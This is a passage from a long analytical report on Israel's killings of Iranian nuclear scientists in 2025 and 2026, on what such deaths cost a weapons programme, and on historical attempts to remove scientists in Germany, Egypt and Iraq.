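| Mansour Asgari | 1958 | Physics, explosives | Former SPND research head; Imam Hossein University | 2019 |
| Akbar Motalebizadeh | 1963 | Chemistry, explosives | SPND; Shahid Beheshti University | 2019 |
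| Saeed Borji | 1958 | Mechanical engineering, explosives | SPND; Malek Ashtar University | 2019 |
| Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber | 1974 | Explosives | Head of an SPND group; Malek Ashtar University | 2025 |
| Seyed Asghar Hashemitabar | 1974 | Electrical engineering, measurement | SPND | 2019 |

Explosives were the most common speciality, with six experts. The institute also counts four experts in neutron physics, four in measurement and at least three in simulation, and several men had more than one of these skills. Outside weaponization, two had done theoretical work on gas centrifuges and two had worked on nuclear propulsion for submarines. Jim Lamson of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a former CIA analyst, told Fox News in April 2026 that the dead scientists' expertise included producing enriched uranium as well as weapons work.

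The evidence of weapons work is stronger for some of the men than for others. According to documents in the Nuclear Archive, Abbasi-Davani, Tehranchi, Asgari, Motalebizadeh and Borji attended senior Amad Plan meetings. The Associated Press reported in 2011 that Iran had told the IAEA that Hashemitabar worked in its nuclear programme, but would not let the agency question him. The claim that the four men not under American sanctions did weapons work comes mainly from FDD, which relied largely on unnamed Western officials. For example, those officials said Bakouei Ketrimi headed an SPND explosives group until shortly before his death, though his published papers are about crystals and electrode materials.

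The officials told FDD that Feghhi had belonged to a small group of computation experts in the Amad Plan and later held managerial posts at SPND. But *Feqhi "Iranian Radiopharmaceuticals innovator" Assassinated in Israel's Airstrikes*, an obituary from the Iranian news agency ANA, describes him as a developer of materials used to diagnose and treat cancer. He could have done both kinds of work, since nuclear engineering has uses in medicine and in weapons. However, the obituary dates his master's degree to 2003, the year Iran halted the Amad Plan, so if he took part in it, he was probably a student or a junior researcher at the time.

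Iranian officials and relatives played down the men's connection to the nuclear programme. Mohammad Eslami, the head of the AEOI, told Frontline that they were university lecturers who did not work for his organisation. That may have been true in June 2025, but Abbasi-Davani had once held Eslami's job and Feghhi had been deputy head. Tehranchi's brother said that Tehranchi worked on electromagnetics, but in the longer version of the interview he conceded that Tehranchi might have managed a nuclear project. Abbasi-Davani, by contrast, said on Iranian television not long before his death that Iran could make nuclear weapons and that he would work on them if asked.

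Most of this evidence concerns what the men did before 2004 or which organisation employed them later, and very little of it shows what they were working on in the spring of 2025. When the United States sanctioned Seddighi Saber in May 2025, it named him as the current head of an SPND group that works on explosives-related projects. This is among the most recent public evidence for any of the eleven, but it is evidence of his post and does not establish that he was helping to build a bomb.

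### Families and neighbours

Because Israel attacked the scientists at home, mostly at night, it also killed people who had no part in their work. Tehranchi lived in a block known as the Professors' Complex. Iraj Rasooli, a microbiologist who lived three floors below him, told Frontline that the strike wrecked the building from the third floor to the ninth and killed his daughter, son-in-law and grandson. Rasooli knew Tehranchi as a physicist and the head of a university, but did not know that Israel considered him important to a weapons programme.

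Other attacks killed scientists along with their families. Asgari was killed with his family on 13 June, according to the Tehran Times (2025). Sadati-Armaki died with his wife, their three children and his in-laws, according to the Tasnim report in Global Village Space's *Iranian nuclear scientist and his family killed in Israeli attack*. The Institute for Science and International Security says that many relatives died in the attacks on scientists, but gives no total.

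The strike on Seddighi Saber's refuge was one of the deadliest, though sources disagree about the toll. The deputy governor of the area reported nine people killed, 33 injured and four homes destroyed, according to a news report preserved by Airwars. Iran's state broadcaster Press TV said 11 members of his family were killed with him, as Dawn reported, and published a family photograph that included children and elderly people. The following month, Ynet reported that 15 other people were killed. The official's figure was early, so the toll may have risen as rescuers found bodies or injured people died, and it is unclear whether his nine included Seddighi Saber. Even on the lowest count, the two attempts to kill Seddighi Saber killed at least nine other people, including his son, who died on 13 June.

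The Israeli officer who spoke to The Washington Post said Israel had done everything possible to limit harm to others and had used force only against targets it considered critical. The deaths at the Professors' Complex and in Gilan show that people close to a target still had little protection. The legality of such attacks is disputed.

### Threats and the archive copy

The institute says the threats that Israel made on social media during the war were meant to deter work on secret centrifuge plants as well as on weapons, and to make scientists fear for their families. The institute is the main source for these threats and does not reproduce the messages, so it is hard to say how many people received one.

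Some evidence suggests that Israel had a much longer list. The officer's statement about mapping 100 scientists matches a later press report that Israel had a list of 100 Iranian experts, and that the people who compiled it called the replacements for the dead "dead men walking". The Annapurna Express took that report from Firstpost, an Indian news site, so it is weak evidence for the exact words. Most of the 100 presumably survived the war, and after the deaths of June 2025 they had good reason to believe that Israel could carry out a threat.

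Israel also tried to destroy the programme's written knowledge, according to the institute. It reports that Israeli forces destroyed a copy of the Nuclear Archive in the basement of the weapons project's headquarters in Tehran, apparently SPND's. A separate Institute for Science and International Security assessment says satellite images showed some damage at both the former and the new SPND headquarters. The images cannot show what was in a basement, however, and the institute does not say how it learned about the copy.

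Even if the report is accurate, the loss may not matter much. Israel took the archive itself in 2018, so this copy suggests that Iran had kept duplicates of at least some records, and nobody outside Iran knows how many others there are. The Irregular Warfare Initiative commentary claims that none of the dead scientists' knowledge survived in writing "as far as we know". That qualification is necessary because the Amad Plan's managers were keen to document its work in 2003.

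### The killings of 2026

Israel used a different method on 28 February 2026, when it killed SPND's leaders by striking two gatherings of senior officials in Tehran at the same time. In a written statement, the Israeli military (IDF, 2026) named seven men it had killed in the opening strike. They included Hossein Jabal Amelian, the chairman of SPND; his predecessor, Reza Mozaffari-Nia; and the defence minister, Aziz Nasirzadeh, who was responsible for SPND. In a briefing the same day, the IDF (2026) said Jabal Amelian had died at a meeting in the compound of Iran's Defence Council, along with the commander of the Revolutionary Guards and other officials.

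Iran International (2026) reported the same Israeli announcement but called Mozaffari-Nia, the former chairman of SPND, its current head, and Jabal Amelian, the current chairman, a deputy defence minister. Jabal Amelian had apparently taken over only in October 2025, which would explain the mistake. He had previously run the defence ministry's marine industries. Israel called him a veteran of SPND and said the organisation had advanced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons projects, but did not describe any technical work of his own.

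His death is therefore harder to classify than Tehranchi's. Israel killed him at a meeting of Iran's military leaders, in an operation that also killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. It might have struck that meeting even if the head of SPND had not been there. According to AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026), the campaign killed an entire echelon of Iran's political and military elite before a deal to halt the war in June. Ali Larijani, who had been in charge of nuclear policy decisions, was among those killed in March. These deaths removed people who could authorise or manage weapons work, which is a different kind of loss from the death of a specialist.

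Fouladvand's death looks more like the attacks of the previous year. Air strikes on the western city of Borujerd killed him and members of his family on 28 March, according to Iran International's *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026). The US State Department had sanctioned him in October 2025. Iranian media reported his death but called him "an ordinary citizen", so the claim that he was SPND's research chief depends on Iran International. Ynet's *IDF strikes infrastructure in Iran; reports* repeats that account without independent confirmation. American and Israeli aircraft were both bombing Iran at the time, and neither report quotes anyone claiming responsibility.

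Some accounts also name Hossein Zaki Dizaji as a victim of the 2026 strikes. Neither of the Israeli military's announcements of 28 February mentions him, so his death should be treated as unconfirmed. There may also be victims whose names are not public. The Irregular Warfare Initiative commentary says that Israel struck a compound near Tehran where scientists had reportedly moved their weapons work, but it names no one who died there. Lamson told Fox News that many key scientists involved in suspected weaponization had been killed in 2025 and 2026, but the article names only one victim from 2026, Jabal Amelian.

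Iran's tributes do not establish how many nuclear scientists were killed, because they honour a much wider group. In August 2026 Press TV's *32-year-old Iranian scientist who was identified by DNA 10 days after martyrdom* (2026) commemorated Mahsa Taheri, who had worked on missiles. In October Press TV's *National Elites Day* (2026) honoured scientists and academics who had died in the two wars, for work in fields including education, nuclear technology and AI.

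## What is lost when a weapons expert dies?

When an expert dies, the programme still has his papers and the colleagues he trained, but it loses whatever he had neither written down nor taught. Nobody outside Iran can measure that loss directly for the scientists who died there. The best evidence comes from the American weapons laboratories and from economists who have studied what happens to research when a scientist or inventor is suddenly gone.

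### The uninvention argument

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that explicit knowledge is not enough to produce a nuclear weapon. They accepted that much of this knowledge was already public and would stay so, but challenged the common belief that nuclear weapons therefore cannot be uninvented. They drew on the history of the wartime American project, interviews with weapons designers, and the experience of countries that tried to copy an existing bomb.

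The wartime history, which they tell at length in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, is largely a story of physicists who underestimated everything except physics. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a friend not to join the laboratory, because he expected the work to be easy once the fissile material was available. By 1945 Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000. Many of them were working on engineering problems that the physicists had not taken seriously, as the two sociologists explained in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

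One episode from Los Alamos shows how much a single expert can matter. The work had moved into fluid dynamics, which the physicists knew less well, and they approached it too formally and mathematically. Geoffrey Taylor, a British specialist with long experience of the subject, reportedly gave them most of the simple intuitions they lacked. The laboratory probably had more gifted physicists than anywhere else in the world, but it still needed someone who had spent years on such problems.

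The second body of evidence comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, including designers and computing experts. The interviews covered only unclassified matters. The designers said their work still depended on personal skill, even though by the late 1980s they had some of the world's fastest computers and programs of up to a million lines. They described their programs as approximations that left out important parts of the physics. They checked the programs against the results of nuclear tests, but those results were uncertain, and a program could give the right answer for reasons that nobody understood.

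Designers filled these gaps with judgement, by which they meant a feel for what would work and which calculations to trust. They built it up over years of practice and could not fully explain it. One tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Younger designers learned by working beside older ones and having their proposals criticised, sometimes so harshly that men left in tears.

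According to the interviewees, a physicist with a suitable background needed five years of this training to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully competent. That kept the number of experts small even in a superpower. One interviewee thought that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s and had never had more than eighty. Another counted about seventy.

Documents also fell short in the factories. One specialist whom the sociologists quote said the documentation had never been exact enough to ensure that someone else could make the same thing again. Production workers learned to fill in what their instructions left out. When suppliers closed or new people took over a task, the same drawings could lead to a slightly different product. Better record-keeping could have only partly solved this, because the people who wrote the instructions did not know every detail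 that mattered.

Several interviewees recalled a time when judgement declined without anyone noticing. The United States stopped nuclear testing for about three years from 1958, and some senior staff left towards the end of the pause. People began to trust their calculations more, and one veteran said that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". A test after the pause showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected some of their weapons. The veteran's remark suggests that losing experts can make the remaining staff more confident, because the people who would have raised doubts have gone.

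### Copying a bomb from documents

Even with a good description of a working bomb, a country can need years to copy it. The Soviet Union had such a description in 1945, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed it on from Los Alamos. Stalin gave the project top priority and had excellent physicists to work on it, but it still took them four years, slightly longer than the original American project. When Yuli Khariton, who led the design team, asked for 70 people, officials wanted to know why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. He later said that Soviet scientists had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments despite what Fuchs had given them.

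The Soviet Union's four years include the time it needed to build an entire nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, so they do not cleanly measure the effect of missing skill. Britain started with experienced people as well as information, because several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. It also set out to copy the American bomb, but it took about five years and ended up with a noticeably different design, so experienced people evidently did not guarantee speed. Money, industry and political priority must also have affected the pace, and the historical record does not allow anyone to separate their effects neatly from the effect of skill.

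MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that tacit knowledge could die out if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations. Later designers would inherit the documents and perhaps some old weapons, but would have to recover the skills by trial and error. They would be reinventing the weapons more than copying them, and there is no reason in principle why this should be easier than the first attempt.

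The argument supports a much weaker conclusion about targeted killing. The two sociologists were thinking of a whole community of experts that dies out without training anyone. A campaign of killing leaves some experts alive, and they can teach. On this theory, the survival of the expertise depends mainly on whether a programme still has enough experienced people to train newcomers and gives them the chance to do so.

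### Reasons for caution

MacKenzie and Spinardi cautioned against taking the argument too far. Scientists in later programmes know that a bomb is possible, which those of the early 1940s did not, so they can avoid spreading their efforts over many approaches. Later programmes can also find people with relevant skills in the civilian nuclear industry and in conventional military work. Nobody could rule out that a country with modest aims might manage with less skill than the great powers had used.

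The sociologists were also wary of the designers' testimony. Some of it formed part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and people whose jobs are under threat have a motive to stress how hard they are to replace. The designers had also spent their careers on highly refined weapons with little margin for error, and the importance of judgement is more debatable for simpler ones. The biggest problem for the strong version of the argument is that five other countries had tested nuclear weapons by the time the two sociologists wrote. All five seem to have succeeded at the first attempt, although most of them had little contact with anyone who had done the work before. A lack of tacit knowledge has slowed determined governments, but there is little historical evidence that it stops them.

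Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes a nuclear weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, and argues that a country would have to take apart all of these to make disarmament hard to reverse. On this view, a state that kills experts damages only one part of the network, and the other parts can help to repair it, as when an institution with money and a clear purpose recruits new experts.

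Even countries with nuclear weapons worry about losing skills. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devoted much of an issue of its national security magazine to how it preserves weapons knowledge and passes it on to new staff.

### The Nth Country Experiment

An American experiment of the 1960s seems at first to contradict MacKenzie and Spinardi. The Livermore laboratory in California, one of the two that design American nuclear weapons, wanted to know whether a country with limited resources could design a bomb from public information. In the spring of 1964 it gave the task to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two later left. By 1967 they had produced a design that the laboratory accepted as credible, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that published the declassified records.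 In a notice from the time, the State Department called the design workable and said that the three had worked part-time.

This result suggested that able newcomers could do without secret documents and instruction from an experienced designer. The Livermore physicists took three years, much less than the five to ten that designers later told MacKenzie and Spinardi a newcomer needed. But the physicists completed a single design, whereas the interviewees were describing how long it took to become a dependable member of a laboratory that built and maintained many kinds of advanced weapon.

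The physicists were also not typical. When someone at a later briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the project's report, suggested that they could not. Livermore chose its staff strictly and its postdoctoral researchers even more strictly, and he put the three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates.

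The experiment tested only design on paper. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country had the factories, laboratories and workers to carry out the plan, so they did not have to obtain fissile material, train technicians, or make and assemble parts. *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment (2012)*, a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, stresses that the men did not build a bomb in any sense of the word. Much of the unwritten skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe belongs to these later stages, so their argument and the Livermore result can both be correct.

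The way Livermore ran the experiment also gives the sociologists some support. Its managers made the physicists communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because they feared that an expert's "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" might give something away. Experienced designers evidently thought they could pass on useful knowledge unintentionally, without speaking.

The physicists believed in their design, but they learned whether it would have worked only after their final briefing at Livermore, when Frank, who had spent years designing real warheads, told them. A country without such a person might have the same design and be unable to tell whether to trust it. The death of an experienced reviewer could therefore hurt a weapons programme more than the death of a talented designer, because a good university can supply talent but not that kind of experience.

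### Fogbank

The United States could not readily resume making Fogbank, the code name for a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s, closed the plant in the 1990s and later demolished most of the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed more of the material. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, found that the NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make it. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

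The agency planned to deliver the first refurbished warhead in September 2007. That March it found problems with the Fogbank it was making, and an emergency effort to solve them in time failed. The first warhead was ready a year late, in September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Less than a third of this, $22 million, went on solving the production problems, which was the direct cost of relearning how to make Fogbank. Another $23 million went on developing a substitute material, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant ready during the delay.

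In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied losing the recipe for Fogbank and said that any new production line for a complex material would have had difficulties. It admitted that the departure of experienced staff had "further complicated the task". The agency had an obvious interest in appearing competent, but its critics had interests too. Supporters of a new generation of warheads cited Fogbank as evidence that the United States could not maintain its old ones forever. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, written from the opposite side of that debate, argues that the government only had to give the work some priority.

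Much of GAO's own evidence concerns bad management. The new factory opened about a year late because the building schedule was unrealistic and the agency and its contractor disagreed over safety rules. GAO observed that the whole programme was delayed by almost exactly as long. The agency had also interrupted its small-scale trials when it moved the money to other projects, and in 2000 it shelved the idea of a substitute material because it was sure it could make Fogbank again. The agency had already learned from an earlier warhead programme that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

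The factory opened in about the spring of 2006 and, by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's account, was making good Fogbank from the spring of 2008. The relearning therefore took roughly the two years that the agency had planned for, on top of several years of trials in a small pilot plant. This was a real but limited setback for a rich country that could call on several laboratories and private industry.

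*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), an article in Los Alamos's weapons journal, reports that the quality of the old material had depended on a feature of the original process whose importance its makers had not recognised. They could not have recorded it or taught it, and bringing them back from retirement would not necessarily have helped. Some of a programme's abilities depend on a working routine that nobody fully understands, and they may disappear when the routine stops, even if nobody dies. A project that has been idle for years may already have lost more in this way than an attacker could take by killing its veterans.

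### Sudden deaths in open science

Interviews and single cases cannot show how large the loss typically is. Economists have tried to measure it by studying people who died suddenly in the middle of their careers. Because such deaths are usually unrelated to how well their research was going, economists can compare the dead person's colleagues with similar people whose colleagues lived, and treat the difference as the effect of the death.

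*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) tracked the co-authors of 112 leading life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. After the death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5 to 8 per cent on average and did not recover. The decline was more closely tied to shared ideas than to physical or social closeness, which suggests that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas and not merely a helpful colleague nearby or a well-connected friend.

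The effect on inventors was larger. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012. An earlier draft gives the number of deaths as 4,714. Eight years after an inventor died, co-inventors were earning 4 per cent less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by how often others cited them, were down by 15 per cent. The economists ruled out disruption to the firm as the main cause. The effect came from close-knit teams, whose members had become more valuable to one another the longer they had worked together. A replacement with the same qualifications would not bring that shared experience.

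Other research suggests that an employer can repair much of the damage. After 845 inventors died unexpectedly, their collaborators' productivity fell only moderately on average. It did not fall among those who had the same employer as the inventor, probably because an employer who urgently needs to fill a gap gives the remaining staff more resources and better conditions. A government that cares about a weapons project has the same motive and usually more money.

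A scientist's death can even help the field as a whole. Economists compared biomedical subfields that had lost one of 452 eminent scientists with similar subfields that had not. The dead scientists' collaborators published less in the field afterwards, but outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist who was still alive. A decline among a dead scientist's collaborators therefore does not necessarily mean that the whole subfield has declined.

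### Lost scientists and bombed buildings

A campaign against a nuclear programme can target people, buildings or both, and German history offers a rare chance to compare the effects of losing each. After 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwanted scholars from the universities, and during the Second World War Allied bombing destroyed many university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses these events to measure how much each loss reduced scientific output.

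Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run. (A standard deviation measures how widely results are spread.) Losing 10 per cent of its buildings reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter as much. The departments recovered from the damage to their buildings, but the effect of losing scientists persisted in the long run. Waldinger also found that dismissing star scientists did much greater harm.

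Waldinger's comparison gives less support than it seems to for attacking a nuclear programme's people instead of its buildings. University science in the 1930s needed fairly little equipment. Modern open science depends much more on expensive machinery, and enrichment depends on it even more. A university can keep publishing theory after its laboratory is destroyed, but a destroyed enrichment plant produces nothing. The comparison is more relevant to weaponization, which depends less on large plants. The German government also created its own shortage and had driven out many of the people best able to fill the empty posts, whereas a state whose scientists come under attack from abroad can appoint whomever it likes.

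### How far the comparison with secret programmes holds

The percentages in these studies do not measure how much a programme slows down. Azoulay's and Jaravel's teams measured the effect on the survivors and left out the work the dead person would have done. They also counted papers and patents, which a field produces by the thousand, whereas a weapons project needs one product that works. A missing skill could hold up the entire project or make no difference, depending on who else has it.

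In an open field, outsiders who have read the dead scientist's papers can quickly take up the subject, but a secret project has few people to draw on and has to check their loyalty. The studies also concern people who died one at a time, when almost all their teammates were still there to help. Israel killed nine scientists in Iran within about a day, several of whom had worked in the same specialities. When a teacher and his most likely successors die together, the loss may be greater than the sum of the separate losses, but studies of ordinary deaths cannot show by how much.

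Other differences make a death easier for a weapons programme to absorb. Papers and patents require new ideas, whereas a country that wants its first nuclear weapon is trying to repeat what others achieved in the 1940s, so it needs competent people more than brilliant ones. A government can also order a scientist to change fields, and can plan for losses by keeping records and training deputies. A university department can seldom do either on the same scale.

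Unlike the ordinary deaths that economists study, a killing may also frighten people away from the subject. Some colleagues may leave and some students may choose a safer career, which would add to the loss. Others may become more committed or see a chance of promotion. Which reaction is stronger depends on the country and on how the state treats its scientists, and cannot be determined from the records of American inventors.

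## Has removing scientists stopped nuclear programmes in other countries?

Attacks on scientists have not, by themselves, ended any nuclear programme whose history is reasonably well known. Germany's wartime project and Iraq's secret programme ended without a bomb, and Egypt's rocket programme of the 1960s failed, but in all three cases war, weak industry, lack of money or outside pressure explains the outcome at least as well as the loss of scientists. A defection did help end Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme in 1988, mainly because of what the defector told the United States.

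### The Jordan and Whitlark dataset

Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, political scientists at Georgia Tech, are writing a book about attacks on scientists as a form of counterproliferation. They have gathered nearly 100 cases from 1944 to 2025, which they summarised in the university's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*. In these cases, at least four states targeted scientists in nine national programmes. The United States and Israel allegedly carried out the most attacks, followed by Britain and the Soviet Union. Since 1950, the most frequent targets have been scientists working for Egypt, Iraq and Iran.

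Jordan and Whitlark's figure of "nearly 100" covers any case in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed a scientist to keep an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction. A threat that hurt nobody can count as a case, as the killing of Fakhrizadeh does. This broad definition helps show how often states have used such methods, but it makes it harder to judge what killing in particular achieves.

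The two researchers conclude that removing experts may delay a programme but is unlikely to destroy it, and could even make a government want nuclear weapons more. Tobey had reached a similar view from a handful of cases. He argued that a nuclear weapons programme has hundreds of key people, and that a country with enough scientists to run one could almost certainly survive the loss of several. He thought that even if General Leslie Groves, the forceful head of the American wartime project, had died, the army would very likely have found another manager like him.

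Other researchers cannot yet check the conclusion against the data. Jordan's CV, updated in February 2026, still lists the pair's paper, "Targeting the Talent", as work in progress, although they had been presenting versions of it since 2022. Whitlark's Georgia Tech profile, also updated that month, lists no book or journal article based on the data. The conclusion could depend heavily on how the pair coded disputed cases. For example, they say that attackers killed ten scientists from Iran's programme between 2007 and the June 2025 war, about twice as many as are well documented.

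Even with the full list, it would be hard to measure the effect of the attacks, because states mostly attack programmes that already worry them. These tend to have money, determined leaders and some technical progress, so they would probably last longer than others even if nobody attacked them. Simply comparing attacked programmes with the rest could therefore make the attacks look useless or counterproductive.

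The choice of targets can also make attacks look more effective than they are. A state may leave a well-protected programme alone and attack a weak one that would have failed anyway. Sweden and Switzerland explored building nuclear weapons during the Cold War and abandoned the idea without any known attack on their scientists, so a programme that ends after an attack may have ended for other reasons.

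Because of secrecy, datasets may also omit scientists who quietly resigned after a threat, or list accidental deaths as killings. Attackers tend to use sanctions, sabotage and diplomacy at the same time. With only nine programmes to compare, no statistical method could reliably separate the effects of these measures, so the history of individual programmes is more useful.

### The plan to kill Heisenberg

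The idea of removing Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, came from two other physicists, Victor Weisskopf and Hans Bethe, who had emigrated from Europe to the United States. In the autumn of 1942 they feared that Heisenberg was building a bomb for Hitler, and Weisskopf wrote to Oppenheimer suggesting that the Allies kidnap Heisenberg in Switzerland. Tobey, who relies on a book by the journalist Thomas Powers, says American and British officials ignored the idea at first.

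American officials took up the idea of kidnapping Heisenberg after the Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from German-occupied Denmark with a sketch Heisenberg had given him. In December 1943 Bohr persuaded Groves that the sketch was evidence of a German bomb programme. The sketch probably showed a reactor, and Oppenheimer formally assured Groves that it did not show a workable weapon, but Groves decided to act anyway. By February 1944 the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency, was planning the kidnapping. If the Germans were about to catch the kidnappers, Heisenberg was to be killed. The OSS could not find him and put the plan aside.

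In December 1944 the OSS sent Moe Berg, a former professional baseball player, to Heisenberg's lecture in Zurich with a pistol. Tobey says Berg's orders were to put Heisenberg out of action if he gave evidence that a German bomb was nearly finished. The Nuclear Museum says Berg was to shoot him if there was any sign that the Germans were working on a bomb at all. In either case, Berg apparently had to decide alone, from what he heard at the lecture.

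Berg heard nothing that alarmed him. At a dinner later that week, Heisenberg lamented that Germany was going to lose the war, and the Americans then lost interest in killing Heisenberg. *Moe Berg*, a short CIA profile, places the remark in the lecture instead and adds that he let slip that Germany was not close to a bomb.

Heisenberg kept working until Allied troops captured him in the spring of 1945. They detained ten German scientists in all, but too late to affect the project. Germany had failed to build a bomb, or even a working reactor, although its best-known nuclear physicist was alive and working throughout the war.

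Germany most likely failed to build a working reactor for industrial reasons. In *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment*, Park, Robertson and colleagues (2026) used wartime records and surviving samples to reconstruct the project's last experiment. They concluded that Germany could not have made either kind of reactor they considered work, because it lacked the materials and the industry to supply them. Heisenberg had claimed after the war that he was only slightly short of what he needed. The German government had also given nuclear research a lower priority after its military setbacks of 1942. If this explanation is right, killing Heisenberg in 1944 would have gained the Allies very little. Bethe took much the same view in 1993, saying that killing him might have made sense in 1942 but that by 1944 "it made no sense", because the Allies knew that not much was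 going on.

The Allies made this mistake partly because they knew Heisenberg so well. Several physicists on the American project had studied with or under him, and they tended to overestimate his role in the German one. Tobey concludes from this that an attacker has to predict whose skills a programme will need next, which is much harder than finding out who was important in the past. In a mature programme, the engineers and technicians may matter more than any famous scientist. The same difficulty applies to Iran, where much of the public evidence about the dead men's weapons work dates from 2003 or earlier.

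Germany lost many scientists, mostly because the Nazis dismissed them. Waldinger did not measure how these dismissals affected the bomb project. Bethe lost his post and went on to lead the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Killing a scientist would only have deprived Germany of his skills, while a refugee could also use them to help Germany's enemies.

### Egypt's rocket engineers

The Egyptian programme was for rockets, though Israelis feared that Egypt might arm them with unconventional warheads. Egypt had hired German and Austrian engineers, some of whom had worked on Germany's wartime V-2 missile. It showed off its first rockets in July 1962. Israel responded with Operation Damocles, a campaign of threats and attacks against the engineers and their suppliers.

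According to Tobey, who cites a history of Israeli intelligence, the Mossad killed Heinz Krug, the head of a German company that bought equipment for Egypt's rocket programme, and tried to kill Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics expert. Parcel bombs killed several Egyptian workers at a rocket factory. Israel also reportedly sent messages to frighten others away from the work.

Most of the foreign engineers left within a few years, and Egypt never fielded a reliable rocket of its own design. Of the three historical cases, this is the best evidence that intimidation can work. The programme depended on a small group of foreigners who had come mainly for pay and professional opportunities. They could go home, and there were few Egyptians who could replace them.

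But the engineers also had other reasons to leave. In March 1963 Swiss police arrested two men working for Israel and accused them of threatening the daughter of one of the engineers. The scandal contributed to the resignation of Isser Harel, the head of the Mossad, and Israel turned more to diplomacy. The West German government then helped to draw the engineers back with jobs at home. It is impossible to say how many left out of fear and how many for a better job, and the threats may well have made the job offers more attractive.

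The rockets had serious guidance problems even while the Germans were there, and the Egyptian government was short of money and fighting a war in Yemen. Israel cut off Egypt's access to German expertise, but by 1973 the Soviet Union had supplied Egypt with Scud ballistic missiles.

Iran's nuclear programme resembles Egypt's only in part. It has used foreign help, but Iranian citizens who trained and taught at Iranian universities do most of the work. They cannot leave as easily as the German engineers did, and they have students who can replace them.

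### Iraq before and after Osirak

Yahya al-Mashad, an Egyptian nuclear engineer who worked for Iraq, was beaten to death in a Paris hotel room on 14 June 1980. The police never identified the killer, though many writers blame the Mossad. Tobey describes al-Mashad as the leader of Iraq's nuclear programme, but Iraq also had senior physicists of its own. Jordan and Whitlark say in the Georgia Tech article that in the same year the Mossad allegedly bombed the home of Mario Fiorelli, an Italian engineer, and the offices of his firm, SNIA Techint, to warn Europeans against helping Iraq. But European companies kept selling Iraq useful equipment through the 1980s.

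Iraq's dictator, Saddam Hussein, may have removed more expertise from the programme than these attacks did. In 1979 and 1980 his security services arrested two of the country's leading nuclear scientists, Hussain al-Shahristani and Jafar Dhia Jafar. Al-Shahristani refused to work on a weapon and stayed in prison until he escaped in 1991. Jafar agreed to return to work and later led the secret weapons programme.

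On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq then switched to enrichment and secretly built a much larger programme, which employed several thousand people by 1991. This sequence suggests that the attacks failed or even made matters worse, but scholars disagree about why the secret programme grew.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who has studied Iraqi records and interviewed former members of the programme, argues that the bombing turned a drifting research effort into a determined attempt to build a weapon. Defenders of the raid reply that Saddam already wanted a bomb and that losing the reactor delayed him. Iraq had also been at war with Iran since September 1980, which gave him another reason to want one. Al-Mashad's death, a year before the raid, plays only a small part in either explanation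 and had no clear effect on Iraq's later choices. The case is therefore stronger evidence about bombing a reactor than about killing a scientist.

The programme finally ended after the Gulf War of 1991, when bombing, inspections and sanctions took away its buildings and equipment. Most of its scientists survived and stayed in Iraq, but they no longer had the means or the orders to continue. American-led investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion reported that Saddam had not restarted the programme, and that Iraq's ability to do so had declined over the years.

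Iraq also provides the closest example of a project ending because one man was killed. Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery engineer, was designing an enormous gun for Iraq when he was shot dead in Brussels in March 1990. Work on the gun ended soon afterwards. But British customs officers seized parts for it within weeks of his death, so losing him was not the project's only setback.

### Persuading scientists to defect

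The United States has also tried to draw scientists out of Iran. In December 2007 the Los Angeles Times reported that two years earlier the CIA had started a secret effort to persuade people who knew about Iran's nuclear programme to defect. American intelligence officials told the newspaper that fewer than six well-placed Iranians had done so, and that none could give a complete account of the programme. These anonymous statements are not a proper evaluation, but the officials would probably have given a higher figure if they had wanted to advertise a success.

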